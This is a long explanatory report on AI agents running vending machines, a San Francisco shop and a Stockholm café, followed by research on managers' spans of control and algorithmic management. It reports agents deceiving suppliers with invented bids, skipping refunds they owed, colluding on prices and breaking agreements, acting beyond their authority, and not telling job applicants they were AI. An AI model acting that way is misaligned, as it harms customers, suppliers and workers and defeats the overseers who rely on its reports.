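Claudius got better at trading but not much harder to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, it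 accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted and declared that a staff member called Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the project had to reinstate Cash.

Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break the system in their own newsroom. The agent running their machine started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism. The reporters were trying to talk the agent into giving them free goods, which customers can't do with most vending machines. Still, any firm that lets the public negotiate with an agent will attract some people who try.

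### Newer models in a simulated vending business

Anthropic blamed much of Claudius's softness on its training to be helpful. In simulations, newer models have shown nearly the opposite fault.

Andon Labs had tested models on a simulated vending machine, Vending-Bench, before it worked on the real one. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the harder second version, which covers a year of trading. An agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and bargains with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. Deliveries come late or fail, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000.

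In July 2026, Andon Labs had several models run competing vending machines for a simulated year, each with the goal of making more money than the others. Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. That is less than a fifth of the $63,000 Andon Labs estimates a person could make, but the comparison is loose because the $63,000 is a guess and rivals on the same street make money harder to earn.

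Opus 5 set its record partly by making up supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. It competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and the three could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices once they learned that they would share a busy street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements over the year, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also tried to become a wholesaler without being asked.

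A month earlier, Andon Labs had seen similar conduct from another model, Claude Fable 5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and that it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one to initiate price-fixing. In separate internal simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Such behaviour has not increased with every release, since Opus 4.8 had largely dropped the deceptive tactics of earlier models.

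A model told only to out-earn its rivals may treat the exercise as a game. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, has said it is unclear whether the models recognise that they are in an experiment. If they do, the results may exaggerate what they would do to a real supplier. But a company can't count on this, and many firms would give the same instruction to maximise profit. A finance director who looked only at the final balance would rank Opus 5 first and miss the refunds it owed.

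### Andon Market, San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Petersson and his co-founder Axel Backlund signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna a corporate card, and told it to open a profitable shop for less than $100,000. The founders did not expect the shop to make much money, according to SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026). But Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

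Luna, an AI agent, designed the brand, selected the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It works through email, a phone line, security cameras and the company card. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post answering sceptics who wanted logs of who had decided what, Luna wrote that on an ordinary day it makes dozens of decisions about orders, prices and schedules without human input. It wrote that it consults a human "Board" when a tool breaks or a question of strategy is unclear. A clerk later gave a rather different account of Luna's independence.

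Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, some received an offer after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Petersson told Good Morning America that one offer came after about three minutes. Luna's standards were also erratic. It rejected people with impressive computer science backgrounds because they had never worked in retail, which surprised the founders but is a defensible choice for a shop. The founders watched the hiring without intervening.

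Some applicants did not know that the manager was an AI. Luna confirmed it if they asked but did not always volunteer it, explaining that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", since it might put good candidates off. This is more serious than an odd purchase, because applicants have an interest in knowing what will supervise them before they take a job.

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. Working out shifts for a handful of people is easy, and scheduling software would have produced and stored the rota. The problem was memory, as with Claudius's discounts. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. It chose a painter for the shopfront who turned out to be in Afghanistan. Its logo, a face in a moon, came out slightly different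 every time.

Customers buy things by talking to Luna on a wired telephone. In June two visitors from a Boston hospital's division of digital psychiatry, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. The shop assistant was not authorised to take payment in any form, whereas most shops let staff do so when the manager is away. Completing the sale took about two weeks of emails, contradictory instructions and broken payment links, and the mugs arrived broken.

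A reporter from the news site SFGATE visited in September and found nobody else in the shop. Screens in the shop showed $60,000 left of the original $100,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The true loss may well be larger, because the display probably left out some costs. Two full-time assistants on $20 an hour would together have earned about $38,000 in the 24 weeks since opening, leaving almost nothing of the missing $40,000 to cover rent, stock and fittings.

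The shop was still open in December, when a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed an unexplained figure of $26,247.21 on the shop's screen. If that was the remaining balance, nearly three-quarters of the money was gone. New shops run by people often lose money in their first months too, so the losses alone don't prove that Luna manages badly. The empty shop, the odd stock and the two-week sale are better evidence of that.

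Felix Carson, who works at the store, told *IEEE Spectrum* that "it's almost like I'm running the store" while an AI works through a checklist. The AI, Luna, keeps track of deliveries and writes to suppliers. It has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked Carson to pick it up. When it asks him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the request to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

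### Andon Café, Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that April, run by an agent called Mona. Mona handled permit filings with the Swedish authorities and the supply of coffee beans, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Fortune (2026) reports that it also advertised for a barista, screened the applications, held telephone interviews and made job offers without help. Petersson described the arrangement as having no human decision-makers, though it still involved humans.

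Mona could handle paperwork in Swedish but had more trouble stocking the café. In its first week of ordering supplies, it bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff explained that they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named it the "Hall of Shame", according to an account by Andon Labs quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

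The main problem was that Mona lacked a fact about the premises that every barista could see, so a reorder formula, which only sets quantities, would have done no better. This kind of error does little harm when staff notice it and feel free to laugh at the manager. If nobody had said anything, Mona would have placed many more orders like the one for eggs.

### How Andon Market dismissed an employee

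On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss a shop assistant, the first time, to its knowledge, that "an AI boss has fired a human employee". The fullest published account of the events is on TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder, a technology publication. The Star's *A real-life Terminator*, reprinted from the business magazine *Inc.*, quotes the announcement. We can reconstruct what happened from these two and the report in The Next Web.

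1. **The rule.** Six days before hiring, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal.
2. **The lateness.** The employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, once by 68 minutes on a day when he or she was working alone and had to open the shop. Luna formally recorded six of these and let the other 11 pass. The employee also charged snacks to the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of the handbook and took no action under it.
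3. **The human prompt.** After some weeks, Andon Labs told Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit".
4. **The first recommendation.** Luna found the handbook and proposed a verbal warning.
5. **The correction.** The researchers pointed out that several formal conversations had already taken place and that they included a written warning. Luna then went through the whole record and recommended dismissal. As an alternative it offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
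6. **The dismissal.** Luna advised that the news should come in a conversation with a person, an employee at the shop told Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026) that the dismissal had happened, and people at Andon Labs had reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Reports disagree about which model Luna was using. SFist in April and The Next Web in August both gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed give Claude Opus 4.8. Most likely, Andon Labs changed models over the summer and The Next Web repeated the one from the launch. Andon Labs seems to update the shop, since the screen in KQED's December photograph shows the name Claude Fable 5.2.

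Saying that an AI fired someone overstates Luna's role in these six steps. The people involved formally approved the decision, but they also raised the question, in words that hinted at an answer. When Luna suggested something milder, they supplied a fact that pointed towards dismissal. The fact was true and Luna should have known it, but telling the employee that Luna made the decision would still have been at best half true.

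Petersson concluded instead that a human manager would have acted much sooner. The evidence supports him, because Luna and Mona were both lenient almost without limit. An earlier Andon Labs post, presumably written before the warnings in this case, reported that the two agents had approved all 26 leave requests and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna even approved a seven-day run of shifts that may have broken California's labour law, for which Andon Labs would have been responsible as the employer. Saying yes to whoever is asking, as Claudius did with discounts, looks kind in each case but can hurt someone else, such as a colleague waiting outside a locked shop.

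The colleague whom Pirate Wires interviewed did not seem to resent any of this. He called the job the easiest he had ever had, working under "a damn near non-entity". He thought the dismissed employee had been unreliable, and was more worried that Luna was failing to make the shop profitable.

Andon Labs replayed the scenario three times on each of seven models. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and more capable models tended to recommend it more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. In a separate test, GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for flattering its users, chose dismissal in only 20% of runs. The choice of model can therefore decide whether a worker keeps a job, but three runs per model give only a rough idea of how often each would recommend dismissal. The replays also don't show whether any of the models would have raised the matter unprompted, which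 Luna failed to do.

The search for a replacement went no better. One applicant had several warning signs, including frequent job changes, but the models recommended hiring in all 21 replays and treated the job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs added a reminder of what the dismissed employee had done, 18 of the 21 recommended checking references first. Luna failed to reach any of the referees, but gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. The models did the same in 17 of 21 replays. Andon Labs finally made one confirmed reference a written condition of hiring, which ruled out the applicant, who had none. Firms usually write down such a condition before they advertise.

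### What people still did

Each of these businesses depended on people for more than carrying boxes.

| Business | Work that people kept | Rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop (Project Vend) | Stocking shelves, delivering goods, agreeing to purchases | Stopped the onion contract and the hiring of a guard; reinstated the AI chief executive |
| Andon Market | Signing the lease, legally employing the staff, maintaining the computer systems, serving in the shop | Prompted the search for the handbook, corrected the first recommendation, carried out the dismissal, required a reference |
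| Andon Café | Preparing food and drink, serving customers | Told Mona that the eggs could not be cooked |

The middle column omits permit filings because Mona handled them. The agents could often do tasks that people think of as official or skilled, such as interviewing and filling in forms. People provided the business's legal identity and noticed most of the problems. Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works at Andon Market, on guaranteed pay, and has said that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone "for now". Petersson said that the company would also step in over an illegal or unethical decision. These commitments seem at odds with the company's slogan in *Andon Labs*, its entry in the directory of the start-up investor Y Combinator, which calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage".

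A handful of shops can show that an agent is able to turn a bare lease and a credit card into a shop with stock, staff and opening hours, and that an agent can forget a rule it wrote itself. They provide little evidence of how often either would happen in ordinary firms, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Reporters retell the story of the exploding eggs and leave out the hundreds of orders that presumably arrived without incident. Andon Labs also now has a product to sell, since in September it announced Pion, an agent that it says can run any company autonomously.

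In some ways the experiments were harder than real use would be. Anthropic's employees tried to trick Claudius for fun, and Luna had to invent a brand, a product range and a staff handbook. The chain of 40 shops would give an agent all three, plus tills that enforce prices and software that stores the rota. Anthropic's experience with procedures suggests these would help a good deal.

In another way they were much easier. Andon Labs' directory entry lists a team of eight, and the company's business is studying what its agents do. An area manager in the chain looks after eight shops and has other work to do. To catch what Andon Labs caught, she would have to notice that one shop had stopped applying its own lateness rule, and the record she worked from would be missing 11 of the 17 late arrivals.

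## Do managers gain time for strategy and people, or are there simply fewer managers?

If software does an area manager's routine work and the chain lets her keep the hours it saves, she is more likely to notice that one of her eight shops has stopped applying its lateness rule. Researchers have good measurements of how much time the AI tools of 2023 and 2024 saved office workers, but they know much less about how that time was used.

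### Email shrank but meetings did not

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a Microsoft experiment on 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Microsoft's email, meeting and writing programs, and the firms kept these assignments for six months. The programs recorded how long people spent in each, but not what they wrote. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft.

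| Average per week | Before | Change for everyone with access | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
| Video meetings | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
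| Working in Word | 1.6 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Documents completed | 0.8 | No clear change | No clear change |

The column for everyone with access includes the one person in ten who never opened Copilot. Regular users are people who used it in at least half of the weeks. They answered about as many email threads as before but spent 31% less time on them.

Meetings stayed the same even though people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues think this is because people can change how they handle their own email but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. For the median participant, only 12% of close colleagues had Copilot. Meetings changed no more clearly in teams with more licences, but even in those teams an average of only 37% of colleagues had one.

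Coaching, settling disputes and planning all involve other people, so they resemble meetings more than email. The extra four hours without email are partly the same email saving measured another way, and the logs don't record whether people spent them on a five-year plan or a spreadsheet. The participants were office workers of many kinds, and the study doesn't report results for managers separately.

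Today's agents can answer many emails unaided, so the saving could be much larger now. How much time a manager saves may depend on her employer. At one firm, people with access to Copilot used it in an average of 6% of weeks, and at another in 75%. A person's employer predicted use better than their industry or earlier habits did. Dillon and colleagues could not observe why, but suggest training and management practices as possible reasons.

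### Project leaders went back to coding

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied open-source maintainers, whose work is closer to management. Maintainers run software projects to which anyone can contribute code. They write code themselves, but also sort bug reports, assign tasks and review other people's contributions. Many took on this role because they wrote good code, much as a good accountant ends up running the accounts department.

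In 2022 GitHub, the website that hosts most of these projects, launched a coding assistant, also called Copilot. It gave free access to maintainers whose projects placed above a secret cut-off in GitHub's own ranking. Maintainers just above and just below the cut-off should be very similar, so a sudden difference between them probably comes from the free access. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

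Among maintainers who qualified, coding rose by 5.4 percentage points from about 44% of all recorded activity, while project management fell by 10 points from about 40%. They also worked with far fewer people. The tool made coding, their original craft, easier, and they shifted effort to it from coordinating others. The executives in San Francisco expected roughly the reverse for managers.

However, GitHub's tool helped with coding, and an agent that handled coordination might have a different effect. Surveys also suggest that maintainers prefer coding to running projects. Some managers presumably also prefer the work they did before their promotion, and they may not spend the time they gain on coaching.

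The size of the change is hard to believe. Only about 16% of the maintainers who narrowly qualified ever used Copilot. For their use alone to lower the group's average by 10 points, each would have had to cut project management's share of their activity by about 60 points, but that share averaged only 40% at the start. Something else must have contributed, perhaps colleagues on the same projects who used the tool, or some difference between projects on the two sides of the cut-off. The effects also weakened after the first year, and the shares count recorded actions, such as closing a bug report, rather than hours.

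*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* studies whole projects instead of individuals. Projects whose developers used Copilot received 5.9% more code, but the time spent on coordination rose by 8%. Each maintainer may still devote a smaller share of effort to managing while the project as a whole needs more management, because somebody has to review and integrate the extra code.

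### Where the saved hours go

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found that extra work filled the time AI saved at an American technology company with about 200 employees. They spent two days a week on site between April and December 2025 and held about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* In the university's account of the study, Counts reports that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Willison (2026) quotes a passage about people who ran several agents at once and revived long-postponed tasks because AI could "handle them" in the background.

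This was one company with no comparison group, and it may have been busier that year for other reasons. Across a whole economy, the average effect on hours may be small in either direction. Dillon and colleagues cite a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found no measurable effect of chatbots on working hours or earnings.

A manager's superiors can also use up the time that AI saves. Suppose a store manager spends four hours a month on a report about sales and wages, and AI cuts this to one hour. The operations director, who now thinks the report takes almost no time, asks for it every week. The chain gets better information, which may be worth having, but the store manager is back to spending more than four hours a month on the report.

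Supervising AI also takes time. If a manager needs three hours to write a rota by hand and an hour to check the AI's draft against what she knows about her staff, she saves two hours rather than three. If she hands over ten weekly tasks and each needs half an hour of checking, she takes on five hours a week of new routine work.

Saved time sometimes goes where the executives say it will. The accountants in Choi and Xie's survey spent more of their week on clients and quality checks. But an accounting firm's clients notice the extra attention and may pay for it, whereas an extra hour of coaching brings a chain of shops no immediate income, so that hour is easier to cut.

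A retail chain can take back the time AI saves its managers by cutting posts. Suppose each of its five area managers spends five hours a week on each of eight shops, and AI reduces this to four hours per shop. Each manager now has eight free hours a week. The operations director could let them spend those hours coaching store managers. Or she could keep four area managers, give each of them ten shops and save a salary. All four would then work 40 hours a week on their shops again and have no extra time for strategy.

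The executives Nolan quoted expected both more coaching and larger teams. A firm can have some of each, but an hour that a manager uses to supervise additional people isn't available for extra coaching.

### Why firms have managers at all

Whether a firm can cut the fifth area manager depends on what she does for the people below her. In the economist Luis Garicano's influential 2000 account, which *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) summarises, workers learn to handle common problems and pass the exceptions to a manager, who has learned to solve rarer ones. The manager passes the rarest problems further up. This arrangement, called a knowledge hierarchy, lets a retail chain teach employment law to one person instead of 15 shop assistants.

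In this theory, managers cost money because they need training and produce nothing themselves while they answer other people's questions. Explaining a problem also takes time. A firm adds a layer of managers when the benefit of their specialised knowledge exceeds these costs.

AI can let a manager lead more people by helping workers solve more problems themselves. Suppose a store manager can deal with 30 questions a week and each of her 15 staff asks two, so she is fully occupied. If an AI assistant answers half of the questions, she could lead 30 people. But the assistant will probably answer the easy half, and if the remaining questions take her twice as long on average, she can still lead only 15.

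Collaborative work management tools, an older kind of software, offer some support for the theory. They let teams assign and track tasks without going through a manager. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* reports that managers' share of the workforce fell by 3.2% after firms adopted such tools. The firms' job advertisements also put more emphasis on working in decentralised settings. This suggests that staff needed less supervision, not that each manager could supervise more people.

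### A formula for the span of control

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, turns the question of how many people one manager can lead into a formula. Let c be the share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes up without AI. Part of it, f, goes on decisions that AI cannot take over. Let K be the amount of AI and g its effectiveness at reducing the rest, so that gK is the amount of effective AI. Each subordinate then takes up this share of the manager's time:

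f + (c − f) / (1 + gK)

A manager has only one working week to divide, so the largest possible span, S, is 1 divided by that share:

S = (1 + gK) / (c + fgK)

Suppose c is 0.10 and f is 0.02. Each subordinate then takes up four hours of a manager's 40-hour week, and AI can never reduce that below 48 minutes.

| Effective AI (gK) | Manager's time per subordinate if f = 0.02 | Span if f = 0.02 | Span if f = 0 |
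|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 hour 26 minutes | 28 | 50 |
| 9 | 1 hour 7 minutes | 36 | 100 |
| 99 | 50 minutes | 48 | 1,000 |

However much AI the firm buys, the span never exceeds 1/f, which is 50 here. If f is zero, the span has no limit.

The formula also gives the number of managers. A firm with N front-line staff needs N/S managers to lead them, N/S² to lead those managers, and so on, for a total of about N/(S − 1). With 600 front-line staff, that is 67 managers without AI and 22 when gK is 4. More AI can reduce the number to about 12 but no lower, unless f is zero, in which case the number keeps falling towards zero.

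Farach assumes a value for f rather than measuring it, and the conclusion depends heavily on that value. If f is 0.05, a manager can lead at most 20 people, and if it is 0.01, the limit is 100. Nobody knows which value is closer to the true one for a shop or an accounts department.

Farach uses f for the time spent on decisions that have serious consequences and that nobody can easily try out first, such as an editor's decision to run a contested story. Farach cites a 2026 benchmark by Pan and colleagues, in which AI models had to choose between alternatives in software and research projects. The models chose correctly 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21% of the time when it would emerge only after much more work. These results make it plausible that some decisions will be hard to hand over, but they don't show how much of a manager's week those decisions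 take up. Models also improved with training, so managers may later be able to hand over more of them.

The formula also assumes that the irreducible work grows with every subordinate. The time spent on performance reviews does, but a monthly board meeting takes as long for a manager with ten subordinates as for one with 50, so such work does not by itself limit the span. Farach suggests checking whether the time managers spend reviewing each subordinate's decisions persists as firms automate routine work.

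Farach notes that accountability may be part of f. If so, f is partly a matter of choice. When a shop overspends, the area manager has to hear the store manager's explanation and judge it. A chain can have her supervise more store managers by dropping these conversations. This will look like the efficiency gain that AI was supposed to bring, although the software's only contribution was to give the firm a reason to drop them.

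### Spans can narrow before they widen

In Farach's formula, more AI always means a wider span. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, reach a different result because they account for language models' confident mistakes. Only someone who knows the subject can spot these, so the firm has to keep experts to check work they no longer do themselves. Xu and colleagues start from Garicano's theory and consider four arrangements, in which AI replaces or assists either the workers or the experts above them. In all four, the span narrows at first and widens only once AI is good enough.

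Suppose a firm has 100 workers and ten experts, a span of ten workers per expert. AI takes over the work of 30 workers, but the experts receive as many difficult cases as before. The firm now has 70 workers and ten experts, a span of seven. It then hires workers who know more, so they can catch the AI's mistakes and refer fewer cases upwards. If five experts are eventually enough for the 70 workers, the span reaches 14.

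In the other three arrangements, experts have less time at first because AI lets a firm hire workers who know less, and these workers refer more problems to the experts. Later, AI saves the experts more time than the extra referrals take. Xu and colleagues warn firms against cutting management layers in advance, because they may lose the people who handle exceptions just when they need them most.

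These results are also theoretical, but they give a reason to doubt that a wider span in the long run justifies having fewer managers now. How soon spans can widen depends on how quickly AI errors become rare or easy to detect.

### Are firms that adopt AI getting flatter?

The two best-known studies of real firms both find somewhat flatter hierarchies where firms invested in AI. Neither says much about agents.

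Ewens and Giroud worked out the hierarchies of more than 3,100 American public companies from their employees' online CVs. If people in one job often move to another job in the same firm but seldom move back, the second job probably ranks higher. An algorithm groups jobs of similar rank into layers, and the average firm has about ten. They measured AI adoption by the share of a firm's job advertisements that asked for AI skills. A rise of one percentage point in that share was associated with about 0.6% fewer layers, or roughly 0.06 of a layer in a typical firm.

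This result is weaker than later citations suggest. Farach mentions the sample of more than 3,100 firms, but the AI test covers only 1,491. The result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, so a relationship this strong could arise by chance almost one time in ten even if AI had no effect. Ewens and Giroud say the test is under-powered because a firm's number of layers changes little from year to year. They compare each firm with itself over time, which rules out permanent differences between firms as an explanation, but not changes within a firm, such as a new chief executive who hires AI specialists and removes a layer in the same year.

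In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023) used CVs to count employees with AI skills at public companies outside the technology sector, and examined the share of staff at each level of seniority. Their 2022 draft compared 2010 with 2018 and found that where the share of AI staff grew by one standard deviation more (a typical difference between firms), the share of junior employees rose by 1.6%, while middle managers' share fell by 0.8% and senior managers' by 0.7%.

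They come closer to showing cause because, as a check, they used only the part of each firm's AI investment that they could trace to the supply of people with AI skills, and the results held up. This helps rule out the possibility that firms hired AI specialists because they were already reorganising. The check works only if the supply of these people affected a firm's hierarchy solely through its AI investment.

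Managers' share of a workforce can fall even if their number doesn't. In earlier work, the same researchers found that firms investing in AI tended to grow. If a firm with 1,000 employees and 100 middle managers grows to 1,200 employees and 115 middle managers, their share falls from 10% to 9.6%, although the firm has 15 more of them.

Both studies also measure AI adoption by the specialists that firms employed or wanted to employ. A bank that hired machine-learning engineers in 2016 to predict defaults counts as an adopter, but a chain that buys an off-the-shelf AI agent in 2026 might not. The CVs in Ewens and Giroud's study run to 2023 and those in Babina's to 2018, so nearly all of this evidence predates language models that could do a manager's paperwork.

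Newer studies cited by Xu and colleagues are hard to reconcile with this picture. Erik Brynjolfsson and others found that after 2022, employment of early-career workers fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of senior staff held steady or rose. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% to 10% within six quarters, mostly by hiring less, and left senior employment largely unchanged. Fewer juniors for the same number of seniors would mean narrower spans, as Xu and colleagues predict for the early years. But not every senior employee is a manager, so these figures are only an indirect measure of spans.

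Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found the opposite for juniors. They measured AI spending at 21,559 American firms using payment records from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment. Firms that spent heavily increased their staff by about 10% after adoption and their entry-level staff by 12%. Firms that spent little showed no clear change. Two of the three authors work for Ramp, and firms that can afford a lot of AI may have been about to grow anyway.

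So even the direction of the effect is uncertain for the current generation of AI. Payroll records showing who reports to whom before and after a firm deploys AI agents would be better evidence than more CVs and job advertisements.

It is also unclear whether flatter firms perform better. Ewens and Giroud found that firms with more layers had higher profits relative to their assets and less volatile share prices than similar firms with fewer layers, but also higher overheads. In another version of the study, they report that flatter firms coped better with the Covid shock. These are correlations, and successful companies may have more managers because they can afford them.

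### Companies that cut their managers

Several large companies have cut managers without waiting for evidence that AI can do their work. Allwork.Space (2025) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was raising the ratio of ordinary staff to managers. He argues that middle managers can slow work down and weaken the sense of ownership. That argument applies whether or not AI can do managers' work, so Amazon's cuts are poor evidence that it can.

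According to Fortune (2026), Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut about 20% of its workforce while reporting record revenue. Fortune presents the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as one of the clearest advocates of a flatter, AI-run organisation. The size of the cut doesn't show that each remaining manager can lead more people. If a firm with 1,000 staff and 100 managers loses a fifth of both, it still has ten staff for every manager.

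Meta seems to have partly reversed its move away from management. It spent about a year telling managers to write code, but by September 2026 it was asking some engineers in an important AI division whether they would like to lead teams again, according to Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*. Xu and colleagues would expect this of a firm that flattened too early. A division that grew quickly might also need more team leaders for reasons unrelated to AI.

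Cuts of this kind are common. In a survey of 15,000 professionals by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, reported by Fortune in June, about 41% said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year. This figure is based on what employees noticed, and AI may not explain the cuts, since companies also remove managers to save money or speed up decisions.

The managers who stayed don't seem to have gained time for strategy. *Компанії масово скорочують керівників через ШІ* (2026), a later article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports Korn Ferry research in which 55% of respondents in management posts said they were exhausted. Without a comparison with firms that kept their managers, this doesn't prove that the cuts caused the exhaustion. Among employees, 39% said that a shortage of managers had left them disoriented.

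## What changes for the workers an AI schedules and supervises?

When a shop assistant's manager has gone, or now looks after twice as many people, software increasingly sets the assistant's shifts and handles requests for days off. Researchers call this algorithmic management, which means using software to assign, schedule, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. It began with food delivery and taxi apps and has since spread to cleaning, care work and translation, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

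### Hours, monitoring, speed and exceptions

Workers are likely to notice changes to the rota first. A store manager who writes one by hand will probably copy last week's and change what she has to. Scheduling software starts from a new forecast each week, and unless someone has set it to account for continuity between weeks, it will move an employee from Tuesday to Thursday to save £3. The employee then has to rearrange childcare or a second job, which the calculation doesn't include.

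Software can also monitor workers more closely than a manager can. An area manager with eight shops sees each of them for a few hours a week, whereas software can log every sale, break and late arrival. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, cites press reports from April 2026 that Luna had surveilled the staff of Andon Market. Despite the closer monitoring, Luna was not a more careful supervisor and let most of one employee's late arrivals pass.

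Software also decides quickly and can apply one rule to everybody. This protects an employee whose manager gives the best shifts to friends, but a mistake in the rule also affects everybody, and the decision takes effect before anyone has checked it. Simet and Bacciarelli, of the campaign group Human Rights Watch, cite its survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared. Until then, they could not earn through the app.

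Workers lose someone who can make an exception, and this is the hardest change to measure. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo because its system gave riders less access to shifts after they missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A manager who knew that a rider was in hospital would probably have ignored the absence.

Unlike Deliveroo's system, AI agents can read an explanation and respond to it. With an agent as lenient as Luna or Mona, the problem for workers may be that it agrees too easily, or that nobody on site has authority when it fails. When Luna was offline, for example, the assistant could not sell two mugs.

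Software can also give workers more control over their hours. Once a language model has turned a worker's request into a rule, the solver applies it every week, while a busy manager might forget it. Gap, the American clothing chain, gave staff in some shops an app for swapping shifts without a manager's involvement. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018) report in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* that 62% of part-time staff in the shops that adopted it offered or picked up a shift. Almost a quarter of completed swaps took less than five minutes. Colleagues took 72% of the shifts that staff offered at least a week ahead, but only 30% of those offered in the last 24 hours.

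### What managers say about these tools

The broadest evidence on how common algorithmic management is comes from the OECD, which surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of its mostly rich member countries. The survey asked about 15 kinds of tool that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The OECD published the results in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), and *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises them.

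| Share of managers whose firm uses such tools | Any tool | To instruct | To monitor | To evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures count even a program that records working time as algorithmic management, and none of the tools has to use AI, so they do not show that nine in ten American firms use AI to manage workers. The list also includes more intrusive programs that analyse the tone of calls, track location or estimate how tired a worker is. Firms use the more intrusive and consequential tools less, except in the United States. Across all six countries, 23% of managers reported tools that reward good performance and 14% reported tools that punish poor performance.

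Sixty per cent of managers said that the software improved their own decisions, mainly because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. These are self-assessments, and nobody checked them against the decisions themselves. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

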